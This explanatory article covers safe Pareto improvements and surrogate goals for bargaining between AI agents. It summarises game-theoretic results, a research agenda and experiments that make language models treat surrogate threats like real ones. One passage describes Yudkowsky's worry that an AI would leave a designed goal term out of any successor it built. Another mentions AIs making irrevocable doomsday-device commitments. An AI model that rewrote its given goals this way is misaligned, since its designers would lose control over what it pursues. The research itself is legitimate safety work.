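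Sometimes a party cannot tell which SPI it prefers. If one SPI mainly improves the outcome of war and another mainly improves the other three outcomes, the choice depends on how likely war is. But the parties may have turned to SPIs because they could not estimate that likelihood.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a party can benefit without solving the problem. It can accept whichever SPI the other side asks for, as long as no further safe improvement on that SPI is possible. In the extended Demand Game, a compliant Bobbesia would gain 3 whenever the SPI prevented a war, compared with 4 under its own favourite. The instruction must also cover the case where both sides are compliant, which they consider a lesser difficulty. They add that in symmetric games the players may naturally settle on a symmetric SPI.

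How much a player gives up by complying depends partly on what the players can commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their random games to compare how hard it is to agree on an SPI under different forms of commitment. They counted the games where both players could gain but preferred different SPIs, and measured how much of their best possible gain each player in those games would get under the other's favourite. Altered payoffs, as in the original framework, tended to make agreement easier than token games did. Payments make SPIs far more common, but within each framework, allowing them tended to make agreement harder, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. A compliant player still never loses, but may have less reason to comply.

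### A floor under the outcome

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution in which each program lists the improvements it would accept, so the players need not name the same one. Each list may depend on how the other program draws up its own. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for everyone. If they do not overlap, the default programs determine the outcome. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to argue over which one, because they can reach the same results under any rule by changing their lists.

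In the armed half of the Demand Game, the payoffs are (−3, −3) for war, (2, 0) or (0, 2) if one country yields, and (1, 1) if both refrain. Every outcome except war is efficient, meaning that neither country can do better without the other doing worse. Each country's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this pair of lowest payoffs, (0, 0), the Pareto meet minimum. Under their assumptions, players always find it at least as good to use programs that guarantee them this much.

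Suppose both default programs demand the desert, which would lead to war. Aliceland adds to its list every outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and Aliceland 0 or more. Bobbesia adds every outcome that gives Aliceland exactly 0 and Bobbesia 0 or more. The only outcome they both add is (0, 0). The countries can produce it with a lottery that leads to war with probability 1/4 and otherwise has both refrain, since −3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 0.

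Each country then gets 0 instead of −3. It could have secured 0 by yielding, but it would have given up its chance of winning the desert. If both use these programs, each can keep demanding the desert and expect to do no worse than if it had yielded.

Aliceland's list has to depend on Bobbesia's program. Suppose the two programs would already agree on an outcome worth 1 to Aliceland and −0.5 to Bobbesia. If Aliceland's list always included (0, 0), the rule might pick that instead, and Aliceland would get 0 instead of 1. So against this program, Aliceland adds only outcomes that give it at least 1 and Bobbesia exactly 0.

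The guarantee needs further assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other will not respond to the additions by removing outcomes from its own list or adding outcomes of a different kind. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone, the rule must not pick something worse for anyone. The players must also accept a longer list when it does not change their expected payoff.

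The guarantee stops at (0, 0) because of the assumption about the other player's list. If Aliceland also offered (1, 1), Bobbesia would have a reason to stop accepting (2, 0) and wait for (1, 1), even if it would otherwise have accepted (2, 0) to avoid war. Aliceland could no longer be certain that the offer wouldn't leave it worse off.

More rounds of renegotiation may not help. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that players may end up barely above the Pareto meet minimum even if they improve on the outcome in every round. Each player may expect the other to concede almost everything by the last round, and so offer only a little each time. In the Demand Game, both countries could finish just above 0, even though sharing would have given them 1 each.

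These results assume an idealised setting in which the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé suggest that the results may still be useful where parties have some ability to make conditional commitments. For example, countries might pass climate laws that bind them only if other countries pass certain laws too.

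### Harder bargaining when conflict is cheap

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in this scheme, which the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges. The program offers its fallback even to an opponent who has become more stubborn because of it. Suppose again that both countries demand the desert, and that Bobbesia would have accepted (2, 0) to avoid war. Once Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will fall back to (0, 0), it can refuse (2, 0) and still get 0, leaving Aliceland with 0 instead of 2. Aliceland could instead offer the fallback only if Bobbesia has not become more stubborn in response. The Center expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

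The original framework partly avoids the problem, because the commissions must treat a clash of leaders as if it were as bad as war. But the parliaments know that it isn't, so a parliament that expects the leaders' game might appoint a more stubborn commission than it would have risked in a real conflict. If moderate commissions would both have refrained, Bobbesia would have received 1. If Aliceland appoints a stubborn commission instead, Bobbesia's may yield and leave it with 0. The leaders' game is still an SPI on the game that the new commissions would have played by default, but Bobbesia would have been better off if Aliceland had never expected an SPI. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks.

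A party that foresees this will join an SPI only if joining does not invite higher demands. The Center considers two ways to make that precise:

- **Participation independence:** a party makes the same demands as it would if the other party did not take part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a party makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other party would not take part.

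Foreknowledge independence can fail even when participation independence holds. An AI might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent joins, but only because it expected the opponent to join. If it had known the opponent would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. Under participation independence, a party can't lower the demands it faces by refusing to join. If all parties commit simultaneously, participation independence and the assumptions about punishment are enough to make each party prefer an SPI. Foreknowledge independence prevents the expectation of an SPI from causing extra conflict with parties who turn out not to use one. The Center has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

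### Commitments made too early

Parties can also commit before an SPI is in place. The Center imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Both may commit during the delay, leaving demands that add up to 120%. They could promise to withdraw incompatible demands, but an AI known to do this would invite high demands from others, so each may prefer a commitment it cannot withdraw.

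An SPI could make such a clash less destructive without changing the demands. In another of the Center's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if these clash, each tries to take over without using the device. This works only if both AIs have left room for renegotiation. An AI that has irrevocably committed to using the device can no longer agree to renegotiate.

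The Center's research agenda of April 2026 mainly aims to prevent AIs or their developers from closing off SPIs in this way. The Center proposes testing whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook SPIs where they would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. The tests would begin with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center would share the results with safety teams at AI companies and try simple remedies, such as giving models reading material on SPIs.

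One theoretical question on the agenda is whether the case for renegotiation still holds when one party can commit first and announce it. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the core argument does not require simultaneous commitments, but moving first could change the parties' incentives. Another question is what happens when parties cannot verify how another program would have responded to different opponents. Even a party that can verify this may base its bargaining on something cruder, such as whether its opponent uses SPIs at all, which could undermine the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. The Center plans to use the answers to advise AI companies on which precautions would take little effort and keep SPIs available.

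The agenda also includes a benchmark for AI systems' ability to do this research. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, although they helped with some tasks. It cautioned that these results may not carry over to later models. It also warns that teaching models to avoid hasty commitments could make them delay commitments that would have supported an SPI.

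In the comments on the agenda, one reader asked why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves, and what tests of current models could reveal about those more powerful AIs. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, agreed that powerful AIs would probably use SPIs, but thought that earlier AIs or people might make this impossible by mistake. DiGiovanni added that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones.

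Another commenter expected smart agents to solve the bargaining problem without SPIs, by adopting a policy to which the best response is a fair split. Even if an opponent responded badly, the policy would avoid destroying everything at stake. DiGiovanni answered that an opponent who expects a different policy may commit to a threat before learning of this one. The policy can deter only opponents who learn of it before they commit, and the two AIs that each demand 60% end up with incompatible demands because neither learns of the other's commitment until it has made its own.

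## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to a harmless target

Safe Pareto improvements grew out of surrogate goals, a narrower idea about threats. A threatener usually hopes never to carry out the threat, because doing so after the target has refused only leaves the threatener worse off. But threateners and targets misjudge each other, and then the threatener carries out the threat anyway. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will threaten something the principal does not care about.

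Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* coined the term the following year. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere and she stays alive. People can hardly change their own goals like this, so Baumann expected the idea to be more useful for AI systems.

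The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He wanted to stop an AI that understands human values from bringing about the worst outcomes by those values, whether because of extortion or an error that reverses its goals. One could add a term to the AI's goals that makes a piece of paper bearing a certain string of characters the worst thing imaginable. An extortionist would then threaten to produce the paper, and an AI with reversed goals would fill the universe with such papers instead of with suffering.

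Yudkowsky thought this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would produce the papers if it did not mind them, so it would leave the extra term out of any successor it built. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its modified goals, but conceded that nobody knew quite how to build this in. An agent that chooses a complete policy in advance might not need the modification, because it could adopt the policy of taking surrogate threats seriously.

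### How a threat is deflected

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a business example. A rival tells Bob's AI agent that Bob must leave the local market, or the rival will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. This is the default threat. If Bob has told the agent to mind the burning of $100 just as much, the rival can make a surrogate threat to burn the money instead. Four conditions have to hold:

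- Carrying out the surrogate threat does the principal no harm.
- It costs the threatener as much as carrying out the default threat.
- The agent is as likely to give in to one threat as to the other.
- The threatener believes all this.

In an invented example, a threatener demands an asset worth 20 to each side. Carrying out the default threat would leave the principal worse off by 50 and the threatener by 5. The agent gives in 60% of the time, and whenever it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat.

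| | Default threat: principal, threatener | Surrogate threat: principal, threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in (60%)** | −20, 20 | −20, 20 |
| **Agent refuses (40%)** | −50, −5 | 0, −5 |
| **Expected payoff** | −32, 10 | −12, 10 |

The principal's expected loss falls from 32 to 12, while the threatener still expects 10. As in the Demand Game, the change is safe whatever the probability of a refusal, because the principal gains 50 times that probability. The remaining loss of 12 comes from handing over the asset. A surrogate goal does not prevent that, but a principal can combine it with other defences against extortion.

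Finding a surrogate that involves the same expense and risk for the threatener is harder than the example suggests. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres are not, so the sphere may attract more extortion. Advances in mining might also make the spheres cheaper. Baumann therefore suggests choosing a surrogate for which the threatener's expense and risk rise and fall with those of the real threat.

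The threatener might also threaten the real goal and the surrogate together to raise the stakes. A surrogate with no upper limit helps, because the threatener can make a bigger threat by threatening to make a bigger sphere. Surrogate goals are also more complicated to use when a threat has several targets. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but each has a different surrogate goal, a threat to kill her pressures the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere pressures only her.

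### Improvements that need only one party to change

A surrogate goal requires only the target to rewrite its instructions, whereas in the Demand Game both parliaments had to. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if it changes the actions and payoffs of only one player's representative. The other players need no special ability to make commitments, and may even play for themselves after seeing the new instruction.

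Their simplest example is the Temptation Game. Player 1 can give in to a temptation or refrain, and Player 2 can keep tight control or allow free access. Giving in strictly dominates refraining, so Player 2 expects it and keeps tight control. Player 1 then gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. If Player 1 binds its representative to refrain, Player 2's best response is to allow free access, and both players get 4. Ordinary game theory already explains this case, since Player 1 commits to one action and Player 2 responds.

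The Complicated Temptation Game adds a decision that nobody can predict. Each player has a robot, and each robot must choose between two projects. The players favour different projects, but the robots work better if they choose the same one. They also share a resource, which Robot 1 may try to steal and Robot 2 may guard, at some loss to both. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards.

Player 1 could forbid theft, which would make guarding unnecessary. But this would also change what each project is worth to Player 1, and Player 2 might fear that the robots would be more likely to settle on Player 1's favourite. So Player 1 also tells Robot 1 to value each combination of projects as if the robots were still stealing and guarding: 4 if both robots choose Project 1, 2 if both choose Project 2, and 1 if they split up. Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so Robot 2 has no reason to choose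 differently. The contest over projects has the same structure as before, but the robots no longer waste effort on guarding.

A player who alone can make commitments has no obvious reason to consider the other player's interests. Player 1 could bind Robot 1 to refrain from theft and work on Project 1, leaving Player 2 to make the best of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often the right way to analyse such situations, but they doubt that the other side will always give in. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, yet in experiments people often end up with an equal split.

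The other players may have committed to retaliate against anyone whose commitments leave them worse off, or may be inclined to retaliate anyway. They may also want a reputation for resisting coercion. By contrast, a reputation for accepting SPIs is useful.

Against threats, the selfish commitment would be never to give in. If every threatener believed it in time, the principal would save the remaining 12 as well. But Baumann warns that threateners might punish such a commitment to discourage others from making it, and that they would aim the punishment at the real goal. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying anything tougher, so that any punishment is already deflected to the surrogate. The case for a surrogate goal is strongest when the principal cannot be sure that refusing would deter every threatener.

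### When the threatener prefers the real target

If the two threats are equally attractive, the threatener has no reason to choose the surrogate and may still threaten the real goal. In the invented example, both are worth 10 to the threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to threats against the real goal. If it gave in to them only 55% of the time, they would be worth 8.75 to the threatener, who would then prefer the surrogate. But some threateners may not notice the surrogate goal, and against them the principal's expected loss would rise from 32 to 33.5.

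The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers a surrogate threat that lowers the threatener's payoff slightly less than the default threat would. The agent responds to it as it would to an equally credible default threat that lowers the threatener's payoff a little more. If the surrogate threat lowers the payoff by 4 instead of 5, and there is a 60% chance that the agent gives in, the threatener expects 10.4 and has a reason to switch to the surrogate threat. The threatener might then demand very slightly more, so the Center describes a surrogate goal as an approximate SPI.

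A small discount is enough only if the principal knows how much the threatener stands to lose from each threat. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that threateners often have private information about this. For example, a threatener may have a reputation to protect or fear how third parties would react. It may therefore find the surrogate a worse target even when the principal expects it to be a better one. The principal can offer a bigger discount, but this weakens its bargaining position.

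Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, puts numbers on the trade-off. Suppose the threatener's payoff from carrying out each threat varies independently around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. Let µ be the amount by which the surrogate threat is better for the threatener on average. Only the threatener knows the actual payoffs, and picks the target with the higher one. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreement. In this solution the principal concedes an extra α/2 for each unit by which the surrogate threat is better for the threatener. Baumann's formulas then give:

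| µ | Chance that the threatener picks the surrogate | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28α |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60α |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03α |

Raising µ from 0 to 2 deflects another 42% of threats, but the principal gives up about three quarters of α. If T is the harm from a default threat and p is the probability that the threatener carries it out, the larger discount is worthwhile when pT is more than about 1.8α. In the invented example pT is 20, so the discount would be clearly worthwhile if the threatener's payoffs vary by about one unit on the same scale. It may not be worthwhile for small harms, and Baumann accepts that in some cases no surrogate goal is worth adopting. The objection is therefore weakest for the catastrophic threats that surrogate goals were meant to address.

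Threateners may also be unsure how much the agent cares about the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) models the target's vulnerability as a quantity the threatener can only estimate. A threatener whose payoff is proportional to vulnerability considers only the average estimate. But a threatener who mainly wants to avoid wasting a threat on a target who doesn't care will prefer to threaten the goal it understands better.

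In one of Baumann's cases, the threatener's payoff is 1 − 1/x, where x is the vulnerability, so very low values are disastrous for the threatener and very high ones add little. Suppose the threatener knows the real goal's vulnerability exactly, but its estimate for the surrogate follows a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The threatener then prefers the surrogate only if it is on average more than about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the real goal. If the standard deviation is 2, the factor is about 55. Baumann doubts that anyone knows whether real threateners have payoffs like this, but if they do, a poorly understood surrogate could have to be much more vulnerable than the real goal to attract threats.

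Convincing the threatener that the surrogate goal is genuine would help, but it is difficult because people infer what others care about from what they do. An agent that spends nothing on its surrogate goal gives no sign of having one. Baumann notes that the agent could make the goal credible by spending resources on it, but this is wasteful. The agent also has a reason to hide the goal, since anyone who learns of it can exploit it. It would be better to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect, or to give them surrogate goals from the start. If a threatener still does not believe the surrogate goal is genuine, it will threaten the real goal, and an agent that still cares about that goal as before will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal.

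### Keeping the response the same

With a surrogate goal, the principal has an incentive to make its agent more stubborn, just as the parliaments did in the leaders' game. Suppose the agent gives in to surrogate threats only 20% of the time. The threatener's expected payoff from a surrogate threat is then 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, so it will go back to threatening the real goal if the agent still gives in to those threats 60% of the time.

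Stubbornness can spread among agents without anyone planning it. If many principals use surrogate goals, those with stubborn agents will keep more of their assets, and others may copy them. Threateners who cannot tell stubborn agents from the rest may then stop making surrogate threats to any of them. A principal can avoid this by showing that its agent responds as it would have in a world without surrogate goals. This is easier to show for a single agent whose code can be inspected than for an institution that keeps replacing its agents.

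The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal counts a surrogate threat as a real loss, so it has no reason to bargain recklessly, but a principal who settles the bargaining policy first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, does. The Center is also investigating whether a principal could reassure others by giving its AI a surrogate goal and then delegating to it completely. The others would need to check only the change of goal, not how the AI would have bargained in every other situation.

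An agent might also waste effort on protecting the surrogate, for example by campaigning to restrict the sale of platinum. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that almost never occurs naturally, or making the agent mind it only when it results from a threat. The second option requires the agent to distinguish threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

A more general doubt is that people seem to make little use of such arrangements, even though contracts let them make some commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two possible precedents, but cautions that they differ from SPIs in important ways. They are single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Plains warriors in North America won honour by touching an enemy in battle. Baumann suggests that anger at flag burning may work like a surrogate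 goal that stands in for concern about the country's fate, but he calls the example debatable and says the goal was presumably not adopted deliberately.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 threat scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its business directory. The default threat is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. The model must decide whether to give in.

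They compared three main ways of making a model treat the two threats alike:

- **Prompting:** the model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it previously answered default threats. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** a program first asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, it asks the model in a fresh conversation to rewrite the threat as a default threat, and in another fresh conversation to respond to the rewritten version.

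The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat. If the earlier steps detected and translated the threat correctly, the probabilities of its responses must be the same as for a default threat.

The researchers had to adjust the models' default behaviour before testing. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the two responses match trivially. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that made the responses more varied and told the models to ignore pointless threats. The results show how the models respond to threats under these instructions, not by default.

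For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the default threat. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, scaffolding was nearly as close, and simple prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model they tested. But they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and it refused to translate threats so often that scaffolding produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

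Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked better with its own earlier answers than with those of the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5's answers never mentioned surrogate goals, so the model learned to respond to a threat to burn money with reasoning about, for example, damaging rumours. The researchers were surprised at how well this worked.

A surrogate goal should change only the response to surrogate threats. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning combined with the simple prompt changed them by about 9%. Simple prompting alone changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10% when they answered directly, which the researchers thought would usually be unacceptable.

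Scaffolding and fine-tuning also left responses to default threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. Scaffolding therefore performed better overall, with slightly lower accuracy on surrogate threats but less interference with everything else.

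The study appeared in April 2026 but used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may well follow a simple prompt more accurately, so the ranking of the methods may not last. Hiding the surrogate threat from the responding model is less likely to lose its advantage, because a more capable model is also better able to notice that burning money doesn't harm its principal.

The experiments tested only whether the agent responds in the same way to both kinds of threat. No live threatener took part, so they did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The agents also had only two options, to give in or not. A real business could respond to an attack on its reputation with its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents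 extract with each kind of threat.
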